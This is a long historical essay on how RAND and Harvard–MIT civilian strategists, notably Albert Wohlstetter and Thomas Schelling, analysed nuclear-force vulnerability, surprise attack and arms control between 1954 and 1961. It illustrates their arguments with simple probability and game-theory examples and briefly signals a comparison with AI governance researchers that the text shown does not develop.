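# How civilian nuclear strategists brought arms control into the Kennedy administration, and how AI governance researchers compare

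## What problem did the civilian strategists take up, and who were they?

Between 1958 and 1961 a small group of American civilians worked out much of the vocabulary that governments still use to discuss nuclear deterrence. Most were economists, mathematicians or political scientists, and some were physicists or engineers. Most of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, California, or at Harvard and MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They wanted to know how two countries with hydrogen bombs could avoid a war that neither wanted. Part of their answer was arms control, by which they meant military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons. Several of them took government posts when John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961. Since 2023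 researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have made a similar move into government.

### Massive retaliation and the Gaither report

The strategists began from a policy they thought was flawed. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would stop preparing to meet every attack on an ally where it happened. Much of the speech, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Massive Retaliation* (2013) reprints at length, was about money. Dulles argued that if the enemy could choose the time, place and method of war, the country would have to be ready to fight in the Arctic and the tropics, by land, sea and air, and would bankrupt itself. It would be cheaper, he said, to rely on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing." He never mentioned nuclear weapons directly, but listeners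 understood that he meant them, and the policy became known as massive retaliation. Dulles soon had to qualify it, telling reporters, in remarks that appear in TIME's *STRATEGY*, that he had never promised instant retaliation and that the essential thing was the capacity for it.

That capacity belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the part of the Air Force that flew the long-range bombers. The first jet bombers had a short range, so SAC kept many of them overseas, within reach of Soviet targets and therefore of Soviet bombers. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, recalls in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996) that Air Force planners worried little about this because they assumed they would get enough warning to launch first. RAND's analysts did worry, and their secret report *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), which grew out of Albert Wohlstetter's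 study of air bases, described SAC as a small number of soft and weakly defended targets.

Sputnik brought the worry to the president's attention. The Soviet Union launched it in October 1957, and a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to the United States. On 7 November the National Security Council heard the findings of a panel of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither. The council had commissioned the work in April as one of several studies of fallout shelters and civil defense, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people took part, and they went well beyond shelters. They judged that the safety of the population depended mainly on SAC, and that a surprise attack in a period of low tension could cripple SAC on the ground. They expected the danger to become critical in 1959 or early 1960. They gave first priority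 to protecting and enlarging the retaliatory force, at $19 billion over five years, and second priority to air defense and fallout shelters, at another $25 billion. The total defense budget was then $38 billion a year.

Eisenhower did not adopt the report's program. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), which Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production published to print the declassified report with a skeptical foreword, credits the report with only a slight rise in defense spending at the time. It also notes that the "missile gap" the report warned of never existed. But most of the report's secret recommendations had appeared in the *Washington Post* by January 1958, according to the record of a National Security Council discussion.

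The most telling passage for the strategists was probably the timetable in an appendix. In it, the panel judged that Soviet bombers were as exposed as American ones, and that a surprise attack by either side "might almost completely disarm" the other's long-range air force. Each government therefore had reason to fear that the other would strike first, and some reason to strike first itself.

### Four terms

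The strategists needed names for the parts of this problem, and four of them recur throughout the story.

- A **first strike** is a nuclear attack made before the enemy has attacked, usually aimed at the enemy's nuclear forces. Example: Soviet aircraft destroy SAC's bombers on their runways on a quiet Sunday.
- A **second-strike capability** is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a full surprise attack. Example: a missile submarine at sea survives the attack on the runways and can still fire.
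- **Counterforce** means targeting the enemy's military forces, especially nuclear forces, and not its cities. Example: an American missile aimed at a bomber base outside Moscow and not at Moscow.
- **Crisis stability** is a condition in which neither side gains enough by striking first to be tempted to do so in a crisis. Example: during a standoff over Berlin, both governments can afford to wait a day, because waiting will not cost them their forces.

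An invented example with small numbers shows how the terms relate. Suppose each side keeps 100 bombers on five airfields, and one bomb destroys an airfield and everything on it. If five bombers get through, they can destroy all 100 on the other side, leaving the attacker with at least 95 and its enemy with none. Buying 100 more bombers and parking them on the same five airfields does not help. Now suppose each side has spread out and sheltered its aircraft so well that one bomb destroys at most one bomber. If each attacking bomber carries one bomb and does not return, the attacker loses at least one aircraft for each one it destroys, and every miss leaves it worse off relative to its enemy. Each side now has little reason to strike first, although the number of weapons is the same.

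The 1956 RAND report makes this argument in words. Its analysts wrote that superior numbers before an attack had little to do with deterrence, because "if the enemy strikes first, he may also strike second." They thought a large unprotected force was worse than useless, since an enemy who could win only by striking first would feel compelled to try. They called the possibility of protecting America's own force the most important element of stability in the military situation. They also thought the Soviet Union could protect its bombers, and concluded that the United States could not be sure of destroying them even if it attacked first, though they did not say in that passage that Americans should welcome this.

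The RAND analysts used Pearl Harbor to answer the objection that attacking a nuclear power is so risky that the mere chance of retaliation might deter a sane government. They drew on research by their colleague Roberta Wohlstetter, who was married to Albert. Japanese planners in 1941 had debated whether their chance of success was 60 percent or 40 percent. Most thought it was 40 percent, and Japan attacked anyway. One case cannot establish how Soviet leaders would have behaved in 1960, but it is evidence against the idea that governments never take such risks.

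The strategists themselves disagreed more about counterforce. Aiming at bases may spare cities in a war, but a force that can destroy the other side's weapons also threatens its second-strike capability, which gives that side a reason to shoot early.

### Why disarmament talks did not address this

For most of the 1950s, East–West talks on weapons were mainly about disarmament, the reduction or abolition of weapons as a goal in itself. Delegations argued over how many troops and bombs each side should give up and how to verify the cuts. By that standard, a concrete shelter for a bomber is no progress, because it doesn't reduce the number of weapons. In the toy example, a treaty that cut each side from 100 bombers to 20 would be a success for disarmament, but if each side kept all 20 on a single airfield, one bomb could destroy them and decide a war.

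Official thinking had started to shift by the end of 1958, when a conference in Geneva took up the risk of surprise attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted at the time that Albert Wohlstetter advised the American delegation. The Gaither panel had mentioned the value of an arms agreement in only a couple of sentences and proposed nothing specific, so the 1976 foreword's complaint that the panel "entirely neglected" arms control initiatives is close to right.

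### What RAND was

During the Second World War, civilian scientists helped the Army Air Forces plan bombing, and the generals wanted to keep that talent after the war. They set up Project RAND, short for "research and development," in December 1945 under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, and it became an independent nonprofit corporation in May 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a short history from INFORMS, the professional society of operations researchers.

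The Air Force paid for most of RAND's work. Prasad and Schneider write in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* that RAND started with $10 million in unspent war funds. They estimate that the Air Force supplied 95 percent of its outside funding at the beginning and 68 percent in 1959. Air Force contracts took up 56 percent of RAND's effort in the 1950s and other sponsors' contracts took up 7 percent, which left more than a third for research RAND chose.

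RAND recruited economists partly because its Air Force contract asked it to recommend "preferred" methods of air warfare. In a talk around 1955, a RAND official explained that RAND and the Air Force both read the word as an economist would, to mean the method that did a given job at the lowest cost or got the most capability out of a fixed budget. John Williams, who ran RAND's mathematics department, had also persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who then supervised the project for the Air Force, that engineers and physicists could not cover the whole subject. In 1947 Williams held a conference in New York to recruit social scientists, and the economist Charles Hitch was among the guests.

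Mathematicians and economists shared a method that RAND called systems analysis. A team drawn from several departments would compare whole systems of weapons, bases, aircraft and supplies under different enemy attacks. The official argued that no individual was expert in all of that, so nobody's unaided intuition deserved trust. The method failed badly at first, and choosing the right thing to measure turned out to be harder than the computation. According to Prasad and Schneider, RAND's first big systems analysis went through some 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the most damage per dollar, and war planners found the result of little use.

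Unlike a university, RAND had access to the Air Force's operations, technology, intelligence and war plans, and the Air Force let its staff choose many of their own topics. This account comes from RAND's celebratory anniversary volume, but Schwarz (2008), who worked there in the 1980s and 1990s, agrees in *America's Think Tank* that the staff had this freedom. He is much more critical of the results, and thinks that most of the money went to useless research while a fraction of it helped to invent nuclear strategy. Nearly all the early work was classified. A professor without a clearance could reason about deterrence in general, but could not find out how long it took SAC to get its bombers into the air.

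Studies reached the Air Force mainly by word of mouth. The official of 1955 described personal contact as probably the quickest and most effective route, followed by formal briefings "at all levels" wherever the results were of interest, with written reports as support. RAND's analysts had presented their air base study to the Air Staff and several commands in this way. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive and RAND trustee, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that the most senior Air Force officers and the board sat in on each other's briefings. Stanton also served on the advisory committee of the Gaither panel, whose report brought the vulnerability problem to Eisenhower.

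RAND's independence had limits. The Air Force once asked it for a study showing that the Navy's Polaris submarine missile was inferior to bombers, but the analysts found Polaris superior. In 1959 the Air Force froze RAND's budget. Prasad and Schneider attribute the freeze to both general cuts and quarrels like this one, though they present the link as a presumption.

### The people

| Person | Training | Main workplace, 1958–1961 |
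|---|---|---|
| Albert Wohlstetter | Mathematical logic | RAND |
| Henry Rowen | Economics | RAND |
| Alain Enthoven | Economics | RAND |
| Charles Hitch | Economics | RAND |
| William Kaufmann | Political science | RAND |
| Herman Kahn | Physics | RAND |
| Thomas Schelling | Economics | RAND in 1958–1959, then Harvard |
| Morton Halperin | Political science | Harvard |
| Jerome Wiesner | Electrical engineering | MIT |
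| Donald Brennan | Mathematics | MIT |
| Bernard Feld | Physics | MIT |

Schelling had the most varied career. He left graduate school at Harvard in 1948 to help run the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, and then taught at Yale. In 1958 Robert Bowie, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, invited him to join Harvard's new Center for International Affairs, according to Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control*, a tribute by the historian David Atkinson. Schelling went to RAND first and arrived at Harvard in 1959. Halperin, a much younger scholar at the center, became his co-author.

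RAND and the arms control school were separate groups, but several people belonged to both. Schelling brought what he had learned at RAND to Cambridge, and Rowen joined the arms control discussions there. The Cambridge group, made up of scientists, lawyers and strategists who met around Harvard and MIT, included people with their own defense credentials. Wiesner had sat on the steering committee of the Gaither panel, which wanted to raise the first force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600.

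But the two circles had different jobs. RAND worked for the Air Force, mostly in secret, and much of its staff had no special interest in agreements with Moscow. Kahn was best known for studying how a country might fight and survive a nuclear war. The Cambridge group met at universities and wanted to find out what Washington and Moscow might agree to do or stop doing. Some of its members still hoped for deep cuts in weapons, which few at RAND thought realistic. In a 1963 passage reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Wohlstetter called all-or-nothing choices such as total disarmament and preventive war "counsels of desperation."

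Advocates of disarmament saw less difference between the circles. The sociologist Irving Horowitz described Schelling and others who preferred arms control as "new civilian militarists" with a stake in the balance of terror. Schelling told Atkinson in 2005 that he did not mind being called a Cold Warrior, but he insisted that he had wanted deterrence to work "in both directions."

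## What did Albert Wohlstetter show about the vulnerability of American nuclear forces?

RAND's 1956 warning grew out of a question the Air Staff asked it in the summer of 1951 about where to keep bombers. In 1952 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, asked for faster results. Albert Wohlstetter led a small team that finished the main work in 1953 and presented it throughout the Air Force.

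*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, began with the Air Force's plan for 1956. The Air Force expected to have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, some 300 larger B-36s and the first B-52s. A B-47 could attack a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refueling, but the nearest bases in the United States were at least 3,300 miles from Soviet industry by the routes the bombers would fly. So the Air Force planned to keep most of its bombers at about 30 domestic bases in peacetime and send nearly every combat-ready wing to operate from overseas bases once war began.

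### What the team compared

The team considered the distances from each base to its targets, to good entry points through Soviet air defenses, to its supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. To combine all four in one measure, they used the total cost of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets. That total included tankers, base defenses, and bombers shot down or destroyed on the ground. They also did the reverse, fixing the budget and counting the targets destroyed.

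In one calculation, better defenses for overseas bases raised the cost of each bomber the Air Force bought by 30 percent but cut the cost of each bomber that survived by 35 percent, which means the share of bombers surviving doubled. The defenses would therefore seem wasteful if the Air Force counted bombers before the war, but worth buying if it counted survivors.

The team compared four ways of basing the B-47s:

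| System | What the bombers do in wartime | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced overseas bases | Operate from bases near the Soviet Union | Affordable against a small attack, very costly against a larger one |
| Intermediate overseas bases | Operate from overseas bases farther back | Worst overall: long flights and little added safety |
| Air refueling | Fly from the United States and refuel from tankers | Safer on the ground, but most of the money goes to tankers |
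| Ground refueling | Fly from the United States and land briefly overseas for fuel | Cheapest, and little affected by the size of the Soviet attack |

Withdrawing all the bombers to the United States would have been expensive because of the tankers they would need. Extending a B-47's radius to 3,600 miles with tankers tripled the cost of the system, and extending it to 5,200 miles multiplied the cost by ten. Equipping and supporting an overseas refueling base added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing based in the United States. The team calculated that a campaign to destroy 80 percent of the industrial targets would cost 3.2 times as much with air refueling as with ground refueling, before counting the effects of Soviet attacks on the bases.

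### The attack and the remedy

For the bases in the United States, the team assumed that the Soviet Union would use 120 atomic bombs to attack SAC. Without adequate warning, SAC could lose 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers. Adequate warning cut the loss to below 20 percent, because crews could fly the aircraft away before the bombs arrived.

Overseas there would rarely be time for that. About five-sixths of the planned bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, where low-flying aircraft or submarines could approach with little notice. A 40-kiloton bomb would be expected to destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the exposed aircraft on most bases, assuming half of such bombs fell within 4,000 feet of the aim point. In the final comparison, the team considered attacks on SAC with 30 bombs and with 120, each of 100 kilotons. Advanced overseas bases cost less than air refueling against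 the smaller attack and about as much against the larger one.

Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, inside the radar network, and using overseas bases mainly for refueling. A bomber would spend only two or three hours at a refueling base near the enemy. The Air Force would have more of these bases than it needed, use them irregularly, and put dummy B-47s on some of them. At home, unidentified aircraft on radar would automatically trigger an evacuation. The threshold would be low enough that false alarms would send the bombers up two or three times a year, which would also serve as practice.

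The Air Force was already moving in this direction when the report appeared. It had always planned to base its heavy bombers in the United States and stage them through overseas bases, and early in 1954 it began planning the same for some medium-bomber wings. In 1958 Wohlstetter recalled that the Air Force had decided "early in the Fifties" to bring many bombers home. RAND's briefings came before the plans changed, so they probably had some influence, but the report attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile.

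The team also acknowledged limits to its analysis. Most of the campaign calculations used one set of industrial targets and only bombers the Air Force had already ordered. Overseas bases looked better for attacking supply lines, where targets change quickly. The team measured how much Soviet industry the force could destroy in a war, which is related to how well it could deter one but not the same.

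### What the 1956 follow-up changed

The 1954 remedy depended on enough warning for bombers in the United States to leave before the bombs fell. The team thought this would protect them even if the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its force, which was reasonable if the Soviets added bombers but not if they added missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), Wohlstetter and Hoffman concluded from a "somewhat primitive" first look that the planned defenses would be entirely ineffective against an intercontinental missile arriving with essentially no warning.

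The 1956 report addressed that problem and was explicitly about deterrence. It also extended the argument about overseas bases to bases in the United States. RAND's analysts worked out a hypothetical surprise attack for 1956 in which 148 Soviet bombers flew at low altitude around the radars and delivered 102 bombs. They calculated that it would destroy 95 percent of the American aircraft. In a smaller hypothetical raid, 56 bombers flew mostly alone to look like ordinary unidentified traffic, and damaged or destroyed 86 percent of SAC's bombers.

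For 1961, the analysts assumed a salvo of 250 intercontinental missiles, each with a one-megaton warhead, against SAC's planned 55 bases. Half the missiles would miss by more than five nautical miles, but parked aircraft are so fragile that a missile landing in the target area would still have about a 40 percent chance of damaging them. Even if fewer than half the missiles worked, they would damage about 70 percent of the bombers and tankers.

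American missiles were not inherently safer. The Air Force planned a first intercontinental force of 120 missiles. If it grouped them in three unsheltered complexes, 24 Soviet missiles could be expected to destroy 80 percent of them.

The analysts recommended some fifty measures, including more radar to the south, alternate airfields where surviving bombers could regroup, concrete shelters for aircraft, and detectors that would alert every SAC base as soon as a bomb exploded at one of them. In 1954 the team had judged shelters inadequate against large bombs dropped with ordinary accuracy, but by 1956 they were recommending them because the early missiles would often miss by miles. They rejected a proposal to spread SAC over 330 bases because the Soviet Union could build bombs faster than the United States could build bases. The recommended measures would cost about 5 percent of planned spending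 on SAC and its defense.

### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Both reports were secret, and people outside the government mostly believed that nuclear war had become too dangerous for anyone to start. Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that they were too confident. RAND issued the long version in November 1958, and *Foreign Affairs* published a shorter one in January 1959. Wohlstetter attributed the belief in an automatic balance to Winston Churchill, the physicist P. M. S. Blackett and the leaders of both American parties, among others. People often described this balance using Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two powers to scorpions in a bottle.

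He thought these people took a second-strike capability for granted. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if Moscow had ten thousand missiles and Washington had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers, a Soviet attack would be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets.

A retaliating force, he argued, has to get over six hurdles:

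1. **Operating in peacetime.** The force must run for years at a price the country can afford, without serious accidents or false alarms. Missiles on trucks might be hard to hit, but allied governments would worry about having them on European roads.
2. **Surviving the attack.** Submarines carrying the new Polaris missile looked good here. Bombers waiting on runways for warning did badly against missiles launched from the sea.
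3. **Deciding to retaliate and passing on the order.** This was hard for submarines and airborne bombers, because the enemy might jam long-distance radio or destroy the command centers.
4. **Reaching enemy territory with enough fuel.** Most American bombers of the early 1960s would still need some help from overseas bases.
5. **Getting past fighters and defensive missiles.** Small missiles such as Polaris had little room for decoys.
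6. **Destroying the target despite shelters.** Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. With strong shelters it would take about 60.

The losses compound. If a force lost a fifth of its weapons at each of the five wartime hurdles, it would have only about a third of them left.

Wohlstetter used the hurdles to criticize the Thor and Jupiter missiles, which the United States was preparing to place in allied countries after Sputnik. The missiles would be unprotected and within easy range of Soviet weapons. Their liquid oxygen could not stay in the tanks for long, so they could not launch immediately. Where two governments shared control, both would have to agree to fire. He also thought that such missiles, like the exposed bombers in RAND's 1956 report, could provoke the attack they were supposed to deter.

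An Air Force general, Dale Smith, objected that basing missiles abroad would complicate a Soviet attack, because a salvo against one region would warn the other. Wohlstetter answered with a timetable in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1960). A missile on a low path from Vladivostok to the San Francisco area would fly for about 24 minutes, and the Alaskan radar would detect it after 11. If the Soviet Union timed a second missile to hit Okinawa when the first hit the San Francisco area, the Americans would have three minutes between the first detection and the second launch. In that time they would have to interpret the radar signal, decide on war, send the order, launch from Okinawa and hit Vladivostok.

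Wohlstetter did not want governments to start a nuclear war on radar evidence, and he quoted the commander of Strategic Air Command as agreeing with him. A bomber can take off on a warning and turn back, but nobody can reliably recall a missile. Missiles therefore needed protection that worked without warning, such as concealment, mobility or very strong shelters.

### The arithmetic of survival

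A simple formula puts the earlier example of bombers on shared airfields into general terms. Suppose each attacking weapon destroys its target with probability *p*, and each weapon succeeds or fails independently of the others. If the attacker sends *m* weapons at each of *N* targets, the average number of targets left is:

$$N(1-p)^m$$

The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not describe any real force. The attacker has 300 weapons and *p* is 0.5.

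- If the defender's force sits on 30 bases, each base receives ten weapons. The average number of surviving bases is 30 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.03. The defender has almost certainly lost everything.
- If the defender puts one missile in each of 300 separate silos, which are protected underground launch shafts, each silo receives one weapon. The average number of surviving silos is 300 × 0.5, or 150.

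The attacker needs five weapons per base, or 150 in all, to bring the average number of surviving bases below one. To do the same to the 300 silos, it needs nine per silo, or 2,700. Protection helps in a different way, by lowering *p*, the chance that one weapon destroys its target. If shelters cut *p* from 0.5 to 0.1, about ten of the 30 bases survive an attack with ten weapons on each.

The formula comes close to RAND's own result for 1961. If a little under half of the 250 missiles worked, about two would reach each of the 55 bases. If each of those had a 40 percent chance of damaging its base, 0.6², or 36 percent, of the bases would escape damage, which is near the analysts' figure of roughly 30 percent of aircraft undamaged. In his argument against Rovere, Wohlstetter put the chance of a sheltered bomber surviving its share of ten thousand missiles at about one in a million. By the same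 formula, with a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, he had to assume only that each missile had about a 1.4 percent chance of destroying it.

Dispersing targets is useful only while the attacker has to spend a lot to destroy each one. Wohlstetter estimated that a heavy-bomber squadron and its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and that a $16 million missile could destroy an unprotected squadron. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. He therefore thought that dispersing bombers could not be the main defense for long.

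### Capability and intention

RAND's bombing calculations are better supported than any conclusion about what the Soviet Union would do. The analysts wrote that the attacks they modeled did not imply that a real one was imminent, and that they did not think one was. Many of their assumptions favored the United States. In the hypothetical 1956 attack, for example, they assumed American fighters would be about five times as effective as they had been in a recent exercise.

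Other assumptions favored the attacker. For the attack to work, the Soviet Union had to prepare in secret, fly long routes over empty country, arrive nearly everywhere at once, and get all this right the first time. The analysts added follow-up waves as insurance, but these were part of the same untested plan. The analysts showed that a well-designed attack could succeed, but to order one, a Soviet leader would also have had to believe beforehand that it would.

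Wohlstetter answered that the choice to strike depended on the alternatives. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack might think waiting was more dangerous than striking. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered. This is probably the weakest step in his argument. The Soviet Union suffered those losses because Germany invaded, and its recovery is poor evidence that its leaders would choose to risk another catastrophe.

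The disagreement is about how much retaliation is enough to deter an attack. If 14 percent of 1,600 bombers survived the small raid of 1956, more than 200 would be left. That would reassure someone who thinks a few hydrogen bombs on Moscow would deter any Soviet leader. It didn't reassure Wohlstetter, because the surviving bombers might have no crews, fuel or bombs and would face a fully alerted air defense.

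There is still good reason to plan around an adversary's capabilities rather than its intentions. Bases and missiles take years to build, while intentions can change in a week. The recommended protection also cost only about 5 percent of the budget, a reasonable price for insurance even against an unlikely attack. A much larger force would be harder to justify this way, and RAND's analysts did not try. They said their study could not settle how many B-52s the country needed.

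### The missile gap

Many politicians drew the conclusion that the analysts had avoided. After Sputnik, American intelligence officials estimated that the Soviet Union could have about 100 intercontinental missiles around 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later, well ahead of the United States. Senator Stuart Symington thought even the official figures were too low. John F. Kennedy warned of a missile gap in the Senate in August 1958 and again in his presidential campaign. Officials had only fragmentary evidence and were mostly estimating what Soviet factories could build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the highest estimates by boasting about mass-producing missiles.

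The evidence improved in August 1960, when the United States recovered the first film from its Corona reconnaissance satellites. The pictures covered large areas where analysts had expected missile sites, but over the next year the analysts found very few. In September 1961 a National Intelligence Estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States, and predicted no marked increase in the following months. Later evidence suggests the true number may have been as low as four. The United States was ahead, and in October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said publicly that American forces could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as Soviet forces could do by striking first.

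Wohlstetter's defenders answer that his argument never depended on a gap, and the documents largely support them. The 1954 study was about bombers. In 1956 RAND's analysts called it a mistake to think SAC would be safe until the Soviet bomber force matched it in numbers and quality. In 1958 Wohlstetter complained that Americans had responded to Sputnik as if the problem were a shortage of bombers, rockets or engineers. Someone who believed him would have spent money on shelters before trying to match Soviet numbers.

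But the size of the Soviet force did affect how soon the danger would arrive. Twenty-five missiles with the failure rate and accuracy that RAND assumed would have damaged the aircraft at about five of 55 bases. RAND's hypothetical salvo had ten times as many missiles. The Soviet Union also had well under half the 500 heavy bombers that the analysts assumed in another hypothetical 1961 attack. In 1960, SAC had reached its goal of keeping a third of its bombers on 15-minute alert. The analysts had calculated that almost all bombers on such an alert would escape a bomber attack that avoided the northern radars.

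Zarate and Sokolski quote the strategist Colin Gray, an admirer of Wohlstetter, who credited him with a military approach to the "prudently presumed problems" of nuclear forces. That is a fair description for 1961. Wohlstetter was right that a large force could still be easy to destroy, and he and his colleagues had found real weaknesses in SAC. His suggestion that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical points in the 1960s depended on a Soviet buildup that came later than he expected.

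By Wohlstetter's own reasoning, the Soviet Union had more cause for alarm than the United States. It had only a handful of exposed missiles, all within reach of a much larger American force, and he had warned in 1958 that the ability to destroy such weapons could look like preparation for a first strike. Thomas Schelling based a theory of how enemies might cooperate on both sides' fear of such a strike.

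## Why did Thomas Schelling think enemies could cooperate against surprise attack?

Schelling explained the fear of a first strike with a story about a burglar. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may fire first in self-defense because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or thinks the householder expects him to shoot. The householder can reason the same way. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling used the story to ask whether two nuclear powers could fall into a war that neither wanted. He had first worked on the question at RAND, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

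Schelling thought the problem of surprise attack was logically equivalent to that of business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with the firm's money. If he was right, enemies might be able to use some of the precautions that wary partners use.

### When fear makes a first strike look sensible

A simple illustration, which is not Schelling's own, shows what is at stake. Suppose a government expects that striking first would cost it *a*, mostly because of the enemy's retaliation, and that absorbing the enemy's first strike would cost it *b*. Peace costs nothing. If the chance of an enemy attack is *p*, waiting has an average cost of *pb*, so waiting is worse than striking once

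$$p > \frac{a}{b}$$

If *b* is 100 and *a* is 60, the threshold is 0.60. If *a* rises to 95, the threshold rises to 0.95.

The enemy's second-strike capability raises *a*. If most Soviet missiles would survive an American attack, the United States would suffer almost as much after striking first as after waiting, so it would have to be nearly certain of a Soviet attack before striking made sense. Each side's restraint therefore depends partly on how well the other protects its weapons. When both sides have secure forces, both thresholds rise, and each government has less reason to worry that the other will strike out of fear.

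### Does suspicion feed on itself?

Schelling wanted to know whether each side's fear would add to the other's until a small initial danger became a large one. He first tried to write down the chain of suspicion, with one probability that the enemy wants to attack, another that the enemy thinks we want to, another that he thinks we think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because nothing in the chain determines the next number, so someone would have to guess each one separately.

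He replaced the chain with one basic uncertainty on each side. Each government has some probability of attacking even when it shouldn't, because its leaders are irrational, because they secretly prefer war, or because someone launches by mistake. Both governments know both probabilities. They also know each other's payoffs, which are the same for both sides in Schelling's example:

| | Enemy waits | Enemy attacks |
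|---|---|---|
| **Government waits** | 1 | −0.5 |
| **Government attacks** | 0.5 | 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both governments, but one that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Schelling assumed that if both could see that peace was best, they would choose it and trust each other to do the same. He thought this assumption was fairly modest, but questionable if peace was only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

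Suppose the enemy means to wait but has a probability *P* of attacking anyway. Waiting is worth 1 − 1.5*P* on average, and attacking is worth 0.5(1 − *P*). When *P* is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so the government waits. When *P* is 0.8, waiting is worth −0.2 and attacking 0.1, so it attacks. (Schelling also counted the government's own chance of attacking by mistake, which changes the totals but not which is larger.) If *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack and −*h* the value of suffering one, the government waits as long as

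$$P < 1 - h$$

In the example, the threshold is 0.5. Schelling found that fear did not build up gradually as the basic probabilities approached it. If both probabilities are below the threshold, both governments wait, and fear adds nothing to the chance of an attack. If one is above it, the other government attacks in self-defense, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. He got the same all-or-nothing result when the two sides moved in turn.

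This is because the basic probabilities are common knowledge. If neither probability is high enough to justify striking first, each government can see that the other has no cause to strike in self-defense, so further layers of "he thinks that I think" give neither government a reason to strike.

Schelling's general rule, given in a footnote, is that a government should wait as long as the odds of an enemy attack are lower than the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from waiting by mistake. In the first illustration those losses are 60 and 40, or 95 and 5 once the forces are secure, which gives the same probability thresholds of 0.60 and 0.95.

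### False alarms

The result changes if danger makes people more likely to shoot without deciding to. A frightened householder has a less steady trigger finger. The burglar sees this and becomes nervous too, which frightens the householder further.

Schelling found a rational counterpart to this in warning systems. A radar operator can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. On a fixed budget, a government that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to accept more false alarms, and a false alarm could lead it to attack. If it thinks the enemy has become more likely to attack, it will usually make its system more sensitive. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, which gives the enemy a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

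How far this goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each government's chance of attacking rises by half a percentage point for every point that the other's rises. An initial increase of three points on one side would grow to four, and the other side's chance would rise by two. If each reacted by more than one point for every point, the increases would not level off.

Each government acts sensibly on its own, yet both end up in more danger, a pattern game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling calculated that two sides with equal basic probabilities of attacking, if they had to have identical warning systems, would often do best to have none. But they could hardly enforce an agreement to go without them. A system's sensitivity depends partly on how long a commander will wait to be sure, which no inspector can observe beforehand. A violation might also lead directly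 to war, after which neither side could obtain compensation.

Schelling looked for measures that the other side could observe. Governments could visibly reduce their own ability to launch a surprise attack, or spend more on warning systems so that the systems missed fewer attacks without raising more false alarms. The richer side might even want to pay to improve the other's warning system.

Schelling gave a numerical example in which a government gains by giving up an advantage. Suppose the enemy's basic probability of attacking is 0.6. With the payoffs above, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so the government attacks, the enemy anticipates it, and both get zero. If the government could not surprise the enemy, attacking would be worth nothing, so the government would wait and both would be better off. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the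 firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

### Why removing weapons can be worse than protecting them

Schelling applied this reasoning to policy in "Surprise Attack and Disarmament," which he published in 1959 and reprinted as the next chapter of the book. Like RAND's analysts, he cared less about how many weapons each side had than about whether those weapons would survive an attack. He compared two sides with exposed forces to gunfighters in a Western, who each have a reason to draw first.

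A country should therefore first protect the weapons that deter an attack. An air defense that gave Chicago only an even chance of surviving a large bomb would be disappointing, but one that guaranteed that much of SAC would survive might prevent the attack.

His example about missile numbers uses the same arithmetic as the earlier formula for surviving targets. Suppose a country needs about 100 missiles to survive an attack if it is to deter one, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target.

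| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker needs to leave about 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

Schelling thought a higher ceiling on missiles might be more stable than a lower one. If a treaty allowed each side 200 missiles, a government that hid a few extra ones could threaten to disarm the other. If it allowed 800 each, a government would have to hide 1,600 to make the same threat, so neither side would need to panic about falling a little behind.

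He warned that the example was too simplified to be a strong argument for an arms race. It assumes that the attacker fires all its missiles at once, without learning which targets the first ones have destroyed. It also assumes one warhead per missile. If each missile carried three warheads that could hit separate targets, 800 attacking missiles would be enough against 800, and the advantage of larger numbers would disappear.

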